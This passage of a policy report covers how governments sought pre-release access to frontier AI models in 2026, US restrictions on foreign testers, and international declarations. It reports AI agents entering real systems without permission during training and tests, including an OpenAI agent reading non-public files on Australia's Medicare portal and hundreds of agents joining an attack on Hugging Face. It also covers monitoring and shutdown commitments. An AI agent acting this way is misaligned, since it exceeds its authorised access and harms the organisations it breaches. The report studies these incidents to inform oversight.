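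The EU also had to ask for access, because the Commission's power to demand it under the AI Act did not start until August. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about the model and request access for the bloc. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. According to Chatham House, the EU itself confirmed only that Anthropic had offered access after talks.

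Korea's science ministry said in late May that it was still trying to join. No Korean company or institution had been included by then, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. The government turned to OpenAI instead and joined its programme for giving trusted governments the latest models for cyber defence. In the same talks, the ministry asked OpenAI to cooperate with Korea's safety institute, and the two signed their memorandum on testing methods about three weeks later.

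Anthropic chose its partners, but the US government may have limited its choice. Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that the White House opposed wider access, partly for security reasons and partly because it worried that extra users would leave the US government too little computing power to run Mythos effectively. This comes from one unnamed source. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* (2026), an article on a trade website, makes the stronger claim that the Commission was told to get American permission before it could have the model.

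### The June order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded access to Mythos. The order asks developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence research institute RUSI, says that the US government would see a model before any other "trusted partner" and that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. The arrangement is voluntary. RUSI contrasts it with the EU's powers to evaluate models, which the AI Act sets out publicly.

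Ten days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". Anthropic had launched Fable 5, a Mythos-class model meant for general use, three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings.

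RUSI quotes Lutnick's letter and Anthropic announced the directive publicly, so this account does not depend on unnamed sources. The stated reason was to protect technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". RUSI also reports a disagreement about a perceived jailbreak that adversaries might exploit.

Most of the people affected wanted to use the models rather than test them. But the quoted wording makes no exception for foreign governments' testers, so read literally, it would also have stopped a British evaluation. The timing was awkward for several middle powers, including Singapore, which signed its agreement with Microsoft on the day of the order, and Korea, which announced its agreement with Anthropic the following week.

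If the jailbreak was serious, there was a case for acting quickly, because attackers could use a model that finds software flaws. But nationality was a crude way to decide who should lose access. The order would have cut off a Canadian official protecting a power grid but not an American criminal, who lost access only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone.

### Britain loses access

The UK's AI Security Institute was better placed than any other foreign evaluator to get access to these models. It had more money than any other government body of its kind, three years of experience, and working relationships with all the main American developers. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, the two governments had also agreed to advance the partnership between their institutes and improve understanding of the most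 advanced models.

In late September, Politico reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. An unnamed British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request publicly, saying only that the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and the companies.

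The request was about access for testing, and it came while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York proposing a leading international role for the institute. It was apparently not a legal order, but the companies did not object, according to a Politico report cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. RUSI had suggested in June that a developer might comply with such a voluntary request because good relations with Washington can bring government contracts, and because the June order had shown that the government could compel what it had previously requested.

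In a letter published in September, the institute confirmed that it had lost access to one model, Mythos 5.1. It said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to any others.

It is less certain that the White House caused Britain to lose access to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which draws on the Telegraph, says the request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing the model. But before the request became public, Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest Mythos model from the institute without explanation. Anthropic may have been acting on an earlier private request, or it may have decided on its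 own.

The administration reportedly wanted to make sure American models were secure before sharing them with partners, and argued that the United States should check the models first because their developers were American companies. The security argument has some force, since each extra tester increases the risk of a leak. It is weaker for the British institute, which had handled unreleased models for years and whose job includes finding such flaws before criminals do.

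If the US government reviewed the model first and finished within a week, British testers could still examine it before release. But no deadline for the US review was reported, and without one the developer could release the model before British testers had seen it.

### How Britain got it back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

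Narayan confirmed the outcome in a speech the next day. He said the institute was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" before release. By saying "retain", he could welcome the result without admitting that Britain had lost anything. According to NDTV Profit, he also credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

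In his announcement, the minister named only one model, from Google, although the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph reported that access would cover all three companies, but his speech, as reported, does not establish that Anthropic had resumed sharing.

The lobbying may not have been the only reason for the reversal. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so Washington may have been taking safety more seriously in general. Washington has not publicly explained the change.

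The British government seems to have had no legal argument. Its memorandums with the three developers were voluntary, and none covers what happens if the US government objects. Britain did have a close relationship with Washington and an institute whose tests were useful to the companies. Korea or Singapore might have found it harder to get the same request withdrawn, since their institutes had less experience to offer.

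When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models. LBC reported before the speech that he would also argue for developing more technology at home. RUSI had already noted plans by a group of companies, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Such a model would give Britain a domestic alternative if Washington cut off the supply of US models, but it would not help the institute examine Anthropic's next model.

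British access also matters to other countries. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a May 2026 agreement with the UK to share information on emerging capabilities and how to test for them. Australia was still setting up its own institute at the time. If the US government stops the British tests again, Australia will have fewer British findings to draw on.

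## What did governments demand after incidents on their own soil?

Some governments asked to test models before release to prevent accidents. In 2026, Australia and Canada complained to OpenAI about incidents that had already happened. One of the company's agents had entered an Australian government website without permission. In Canada, the company had closed a user's account over violent posts without telling the police, months before she killed eight people.

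The Australian case was one of several that year in which AI agents entered real systems during training or tests. In mid-July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, from bzh.life, says Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. This may not have been the first known case of its kind, as the report describes it, because Anthropic's tests went back further. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents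 involving its agents. National leaders cited these events in their statements that autumn.

### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered the Australian site was an internal OpenAI model that lacked the usual safeguards of the public versions and was assigned to research medical spending. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had reached patient records.

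On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on those documents.

| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in California) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing past tests |
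| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tips |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it from New York |
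| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |

Almost 12 weeks passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's email. For about the first eight, the company had apparently not noticed what its own agent had done, which is arguably more worrying than the roughly four weeks when it knew but had not told Australia.

Albanese said Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman and that he was deeply disappointed by the late notice, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His reported remarks did not include a deadline for OpenAI or a threat of penalties. He announced a forensic investigation and a taskforce to review how the government handles AI incidents, and he wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the agent. Much of what he demanded was from his own officials. His deputy, Richard Marles,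 called the impact "relatively minor".

Parliament's joint committee on AI held its hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The committee's chair, Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". In September, Marles had said that the agent's contacts with three other websites appeared normal, but OpenAI now confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

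Kwon apologised and accepted most of the criticism. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". When the committee asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he replied that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and agreed that they should have done so. He listed several changes:

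- OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, even before it fully understood an incident.
- It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.
- It now monitored models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet.

According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said the monitoring had already allowed OpenAI to warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. He also said the company would support a law requiring disclosure of incidents.

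He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. That is a strong argument for a reporting duty, but it shows how much the duty would depend on the developer. OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to help search some 50,000 terabytes of records, which cost more than $500,000 a day. An Australian agency would struggle to repeat that search even if it had the records. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar case in Australia. Both companies had searched their own records, so the committee was relying on their word.

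The Australian government has since been considering whether to require reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and whether the breach broke Australian law. There are no reports of a fine or a prosecution. The government also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, although it dropped its proposed guardrails in December 2025. If that law covered only models on the market, as the EU's AI Act largely does, it would not cover an internal model such as this one.

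The tabled emails show that a reporting law would also need a government body competent to handle the reports. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact and had not contacted the AI Safety Institute by the time the minister's office asked about it. Although the government wanted OpenAI to notify it sooner, the agency's head of information security also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent.

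### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada complained about how OpenAI had handled information about a user. In June 2025 the company closed the user's ChatGPT account over troubling posts, some describing gun violence. Its staff decided not to tell the police because they saw no credible or imminent plan. On 10 February 2026 the user shot and killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and found that she had got around the ban by opening a second account.

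Four federal ministers met OpenAI representatives in Ottawa two weeks later. AI minister Evan Solomon said the government wanted "some hard proposals, some concrete action", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser said, without setting a date, that the government would make changes itself if they did not come "very quickly", according to Castanet's *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?*.

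OpenAI answered by letter within two days. It promised to improve how it refers cases to the police and detects banned users who return, to set up direct contacts with Canadian authorities, and to do more to connect users with local mental health services. It also said that it had changed its rules "several months ago", which was before the ministers asked for anything, and that it would have reported the account under the current rules.

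Solomon complained that the letter lacked a detailed plan, and asked how human reviewers make their decisions, when they escalate a case, and how the company balances privacy against public safety (Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s changes after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). On 4 March he told Altman by video call that the people of Tumbler Ridge deserved an apology, which the company later gave. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, made the firmest request, for a national threshold at which all AI companies must report people who are planning violence, with "clear consequences" for companies that do not (Castanet's *Solomon to meet OpenAI CEO Altman in wake of mass killings*).

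By the end of April the federal government was more willing to wait. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* reports that Solomon wanted to see the company's information before regulating, and that he warned that "hard cases make bad laws". He also corrected his earlier statement that Canada's safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, since the two sides were still settling what the institute would receive. His caution was reasonable, because a badly drafted rule could send the police thousands of private conversations that pose no danger. But waiting also meant that OpenAI could delay the law by supplying the information slowly.

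### Did a legal duty follow?

By early December 2026 it had not. The government's chatbot bill, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), addresses the Tumbler Ridge problem in two ways. Clause 51 says a chatbot operator "must" have measures that interrupt the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone, and that direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Clause 17, which covers telling the police, is much weaker and requires a new regulator to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

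The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury. This threshold is lower than the credible or imminent planning OpenAI looked for in 2025, so the guidelines might well have covered the shooter's account. But ignoring a guideline would not in itself break the law. Clause 52 allows regulations to add measures for such emergencies, and the government could perhaps use it to make notification compulsory. The bill does not require companies to search their services for harmful content.

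Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance* puts the maximum administrative penalty at C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum for offences at C$20 million or 5 percent. These penalties would probably apply to OpenAI. The bill covers only chatbots capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, but the law firm Osler, in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, expects it to extend to general-purpose assistants, because a chatbot needs only the capability, whether or not its maker intended that use.

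The bill was still in committee in December and still needed to pass both houses. Conservative MPs feared that it could lead to censorship, and Culture Minister Marc Miller said he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

In July, British Columbia was considering a lawsuit against OpenAI, and in September the province's attorney general said she had asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was not clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT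 reports*, 2026).

Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick, whose daughter died by suicide, has asked for more than the ministers did. She is suing OpenAI in California and wants the court to make it submit to independent safety audits (Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). No court has tested her allegations.

### Compared with summit language

Australia and Canada each complained to OpenAI about a single failure. Officials could easily check afterwards whether the company had warned an affected agency or given the police a contact, whereas the request for transparency at Bletchley was too vague to check.

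At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish their frameworks before a fixed date, but in the Australian case, the only reported time limits for disclosure were OpenAI's own. According to a news report quoted in the tabled emails, the company planned to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation.

Neither Canada nor Australia had a penalty ready, though Canada threatened to legislate and Australia began to consider it. OpenAI nevertheless replied to Ottawa within two days and sent an executive to Sydney less than two weeks after Albanese's announcement. Publicity probably explains much of this speed. Only OpenAI could answer for the Medicare portal, whereas a company can leave a request made at a summit to its competitors.

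Both governments complained about past harm and mostly sought earlier warning in future. Even a warning within 48 hours would reach the victim after the intrusion. In the reported exchanges, neither government asked to test OpenAI's next model before release. Canada's safety institute did seek the company's protocols, which could show how OpenAI handles dangerous users but not what its next model can do.

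In November, Canada also signed the non-binding Paris declaration, which provides for early warnings of serious AI incidents. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau as saying that anyone who wants to know how well voluntary standards work should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge".

Around the end of that month, attackers using AI hit Canadian federal systems, affecting at least 4,600 people and organisations. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that Solomon responded by calling for an international board to be set up "very quickly", a request to other governments rather than to a company. In the reported remarks, Solomon did not name any developer as responsible.

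## What did the two leaders' calls of autumn 2026 ask for?

On 21 September 2026, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an international appeal about AI systems that enter real systems without permission. The 22 leaders behind it asked companies for "mandatory" testing before release and asked that independent evaluators get enough access to judge the risks. One of the 22, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, signed it three days before he announced the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

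On 9 November France brought governments and developers together for the Paris Call for AI safety and security, also known as the Paris declaration. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, so other governments can now remind the two companies of what they promised. But the developers did not promise in the declaration to test models before release.

### The September text

Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that the initiative was a response to concerns from AI companies' own representatives, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He recalled in a Wall Street Journal interview that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to support it within ten minutes, according to the Greek site reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*.

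The leaders "call for" three things. The table follows the text of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Addressee | Request | Kind | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Safety protocols with "mandatory" testing before release; "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators | Disclosure and access | Who imposes the tests and judges the access |
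| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards; shared reports of serious incidents; evaluation expertise for every region | Mainly disclosure | What counts as serious, and how soon to report it |
| UN member states | "Explore" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Possible future verification | The thresholds, the powers and any date |

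"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the text, but it appears in a request for "Companies to develop transparent safety protocols". A company that writes its own protocol can make a test compulsory for its staff and later remove it. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. The leaders could have asked governments to require the tests by law. The EU's AI Act already required providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, so the German and Spanish leaders were asking companies for less than EU law did.

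The request for access is better drafted than most earlier ones because it states a purpose, "to assess risks". In 2024 the British and American institutes had to test an early version of OpenAI's o1 that had trouble using software tools. Under the September wording, they could have argued that this access was not sufficient. But the leaders did not settle who counts as a qualified evaluator, and a company writing its own protocol would presumably decide that too.

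It is unclear who would report incidents to whom. If governments reported only to each other, Australia would still have had to wait for OpenAI to notice what its agent had done and tell someone. The same point includes a request that all regions have access to "trusted evaluation", meaning access to expertise, which would help countries that cannot afford to run their own tests.

Verification comes up only in the request to UN members, which uses the verb "explore", so a government could comply by attending one meeting. "Enable" is also weaker than "carry out", since an institution might approve inspectors or collect data without checking any company itself. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the text gives it no power to inspect. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would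 still have to negotiate the thresholds and any testing regime.

Some press reports made the Call sound firmer than it was. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch) reports that the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks, and Anews describes the companies' protocols as "verifiable", but none of this is in the English text.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched and repeated almost word for word its proposal for an institution, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports. He also encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the UN's Scientific Panel.

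### Who signed, and who met in October

The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The countries were:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
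- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

The United States and China were not on the first list of endorsers. Neither were the UK, France, Japan and South Korea, four of the middle powers that had done most on frontier AI. Their absence does not show that they objected, because other leaders could still endorse the statement.

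France shared much of the Call's aim. It was about to hold its own Security Council meeting on frontier AI, and in November its Paris text credited the September Call with helping to lay "the groundwork for concrete cooperation". Britain had a separate plan. A joint British and Canadian statement from October, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), lists recent steps by both countries on AI security, including Carney's signature on the Call and Prime Minister Andy Burnham's promise to put AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, but does not explain why Burnham had not signed.

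South Korea's AI Basic Act already required more disclosure than the leaders asked of companies, but that does not show what the South Korean government thought of the Call. Japan explained its position in November, when it already had the Paris text.

Støre and Stubb held a follow-up meeting online on 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part, and the two hosts issued a joint statement at the end, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), which cites the Norwegian government's website. The participants had not necessarily signed.

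Romania was not among the first signatories but sent its foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu. He offered to share his country's experience of security threats, particularly in thematic groups. The initiative therefore seems to have been moving from a single appeal towards regular work. His ministry also raised military uses of AI, which the September text does not cover. In the published Romanian account, he did not ask anything of a particular developer.

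### What developers promised in Paris

Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that President Emmanuel Macron held the November meeting by video link with about 50 participants. France invited Japan only late the week before, according to Nippon.com's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*, so Japan, at least, had little time to prepare.

The main promises below come from the full text on Government.nl.

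| Subject | Who promises | Promise | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model risks | Developers | "Disclose" capabilities, limitations and known risks | No recipient or deadline |
| Outside testing | Developers | "Support" evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate", and in line with existing arrangements |
| Shutdown | Developers | Build mechanisms to stop a model, even in training or internal use | Only operations "within their control"; no stated trigger |
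| Evaluation | All signatories | Create a common framework; publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | No date; no rule on what is sensitive |
| Incidents | All signatories | Share information and set up early warnings | No time limit; any new mechanism is only to be explored |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Offer secure, confidential channels | No means of protecting staff in other countries |

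The promise to disclose is the most straightforward, since the developers "commit" to it without adding "as appropriate". But it covers only "known risks", so a company that never tested whether its model could help make a virus would have nothing to report on the subject.

The developers were much more careful about access. They agreed to support outside evaluation where it was "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already worked with the American and British institutes could keep doing so without taking on new obligations to Finland or the Netherlands. The existing arrangements might even include Washington's wish to see models first, which had caused the dispute over British testing a few weeks earlier. BetaKit reports that the companies committed to "permitting some independent testing".

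Another sentence could be more useful to a foreign government. In it, the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments had mostly limited their role in testing to models developed in their own countries, and this sentence has no such limit. Norway could therefore recognise a testing standard and ask OpenAI to meet it for any model sold there. But the text doesn't say which country's authorities are competent, so OpenAI could answer that it follows American standards.

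In the Paris Call, the developers promised to have a way of stopping a model, including during training and internal use. The promise therefore covers a model like the one that entered the Medicare portal, and it goes further than the EU's AI Act, which largely leaves out models that a company keeps for its own use. However, the developers did not say when they would stop a model. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", in which someone edits a downloaded open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but they offered no specific remedy.

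The common evaluation framework is meant to focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. If the signatories publish their findings in one format, officials will be able to compare developers much more easily than they could with the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. A shared public repository "could" hold testing methods and results. The most serious findings would probably stay out of it, because the rule covers only non-sensitive findings. The British and American institutes withheld their biology results on Claude and o1 in 2024, and they could do the same under this rule.

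The section on incidents opens with a commitment to early warning systems, but its wording on sharing information is weaker. The signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing "timely information" about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, including "precursor signals of serious harm", which could mean near misses. OpenAI was contrite about taking four weeks to tell Australia, but another company could argue that the same delay was timely.

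Governments made one promise that might help with verification, since an employee could use the new channels to tell a foreign government about a broken commitment. A Dutch ministry could keep the employee's name confidential, but it could do very little if a Californian employer identified and fired them.

The published versions also differ on verification. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification" from the same sentence. The difference has little practical effect, because the full Dutch copy uses the word only in that sentence and in none of the commitments.

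### Who signed in Paris

Canada lists six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September Call. Government.nl also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but this is probably a mistake. Japan has said it did not sign, and the nine states on Government.nl's list are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders Al Bayan reported as taking part.

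The number of companies also varies by source. The Prime Minister of Canada names ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Government.nl leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven. Canada noted that the list was still changing, which may explain part of the difference.

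Google and Meta did not sign, although both had signed the Seoul commitments, and no Chinese company is on any of the lists. Four civil-society organisations signed, including SaferAI, whose researchers had given the companies' safety frameworks low marks in 2025, and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

The United States sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, but did not sign. Al Bayan found no official EU representative among the participants. That was odd, because the European Commission can legally demand the access that the Paris signatories could only request.

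Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi took part and published her remarks, which ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reproduces. She called loss of control and the use of AI for cyberattacks new security challenges that no country could handle alone. But she said there were various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different forms of oversight, and that countries should discuss them further while encouraging innovation.

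The next day Takaichi's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any approach yet. Takaichi herself had proposed that countries make better use of the Hiroshima process. Japan also hopes to host an AI summit soon. Nobody outside the companies checks the answers they give in the Hiroshima process, but Google and Amazon have taken part in it, and neither signed in Paris.

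Britain gave less of an explanation. Burnham joined the meeting. According to Libnanews' summary of Downing Street's account, he offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and promised to advance international standards through the G20. The summary mentions neither a British signature nor a reason for withholding one.

### Would existing laws work better?

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the September leaders' wish to protect society but thought they had misunderstood the problem. In his view, governments are losing control of the companies that make the technology, and a global agreement would take years to negotiate while those companies carried on as before. He told the agency that supplied cash.ch's report that the EU and the United States could already act by enforcing European legislation and the laws against computer attacks.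 He expected irresponsible behaviour to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

He is right about speed, since the Commission sent questions to developers within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers, while the September leaders asked UN members only to explore an institution. The fines he wants are also partly available, because a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be billions of dollars for a company as large as Google.

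But existing law has gaps. The AI Act has limited reach over internal models, and laws against hacking usually require intent, which would be hard to prove against an executive whose AI agent broke into a system without instructions. Spielkamp's approach also leaves a country like Kenya dependent on prosecutors and regulators in Brussels and Washington. Governments can use existing law and still support the Call, as von der Leyen did when she signed it while her Commission was questioning the same companies under the AI Act.

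Many analysts doubt that a global body could achieve much without American and Chinese support, according to reporter.gr, which adds that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI rather than build it. France partly avoided this problem by dealing with the companies directly, since OpenAI and Anthropic can promise disclosure without the US government's signature. But the US government had shown in the summer and autumn that it could still get developers to withhold models from foreigners.

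### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham announced his plan for the G20, which includes both the United States and China, at the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after Støre and Stubb launched their Call. He promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" that would ensure "the transparency and access we need", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He did not define "access", and within days Britain's own access to new models was in doubt.

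Burnham's model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He said the G20 formed small working groups, which agreed on principles that each country put into effect itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the United States was at the centre of the 2008 crisis and hosted the first leaders' summit on it, whereas in 2026 it was telling the Security Council that AI needed no new global structures.

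Britain began with a smaller agreement, an October statement with Canada that asked nothing new of developers. The two governments, which both had testing institutes, said they would develop "interoperable" AI security standards, meaning that each country could recognise practices the other had approved. They also planned regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, and would explore coordinated tests. They agreed to use the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports where appropriate.

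Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. He proposed four safeguards:

- Humans should keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene.
- Developers should have to be open about risks and report incidents.
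- Independent experts should be able to assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI should benefit the public, for instance in science and medicine.

The second safeguard is a request for disclosure, and the third is a request for access, perhaps with some verification. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* calls the third "independent verification of development". IBTimes UK gives a fuller description, in which experts would assess a company's risk management, but they might do this from documents the company chose to give them. Neither report mentions a compute threshold, a deadline for reporting incidents or a penalty.

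Burnham asked the G20 for duties that Britain had not yet fully imposed. If Britain had passed a law first, its negotiators would have had a working example to offer the other members.

The timetable may be the bigger problem, because the summit was a year away. Before Burnham spoke, the AI Security Institute had warned him by letter that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was "highly uncertain" about this. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit, and he wanted international work to start at once. The institute was expected to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

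G20 leaders work by consensus, so the United States or China could remove any safeguard it disliked from the Manchester text. The four middle powers missing from the first list of September signatories are all G20 members and will have a say in the drafting. Norway and Singapore are not members, and Finland is represented only through the EU, so Støre and Stubb may need a British invitation to take part themselves.

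## Who supports an international inspection body like the IAEA?

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre have come closest to supporting an international inspection body for frontier AI. Their Call proposes an institution that Støre compared in September 2026 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Stubb said that month that he would like a similar body within the UN. Canada, France and the UK have described looser arrangements. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and international inspectors would need the US government's consent to enter an American laboratory.

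### How the IAEA verifies

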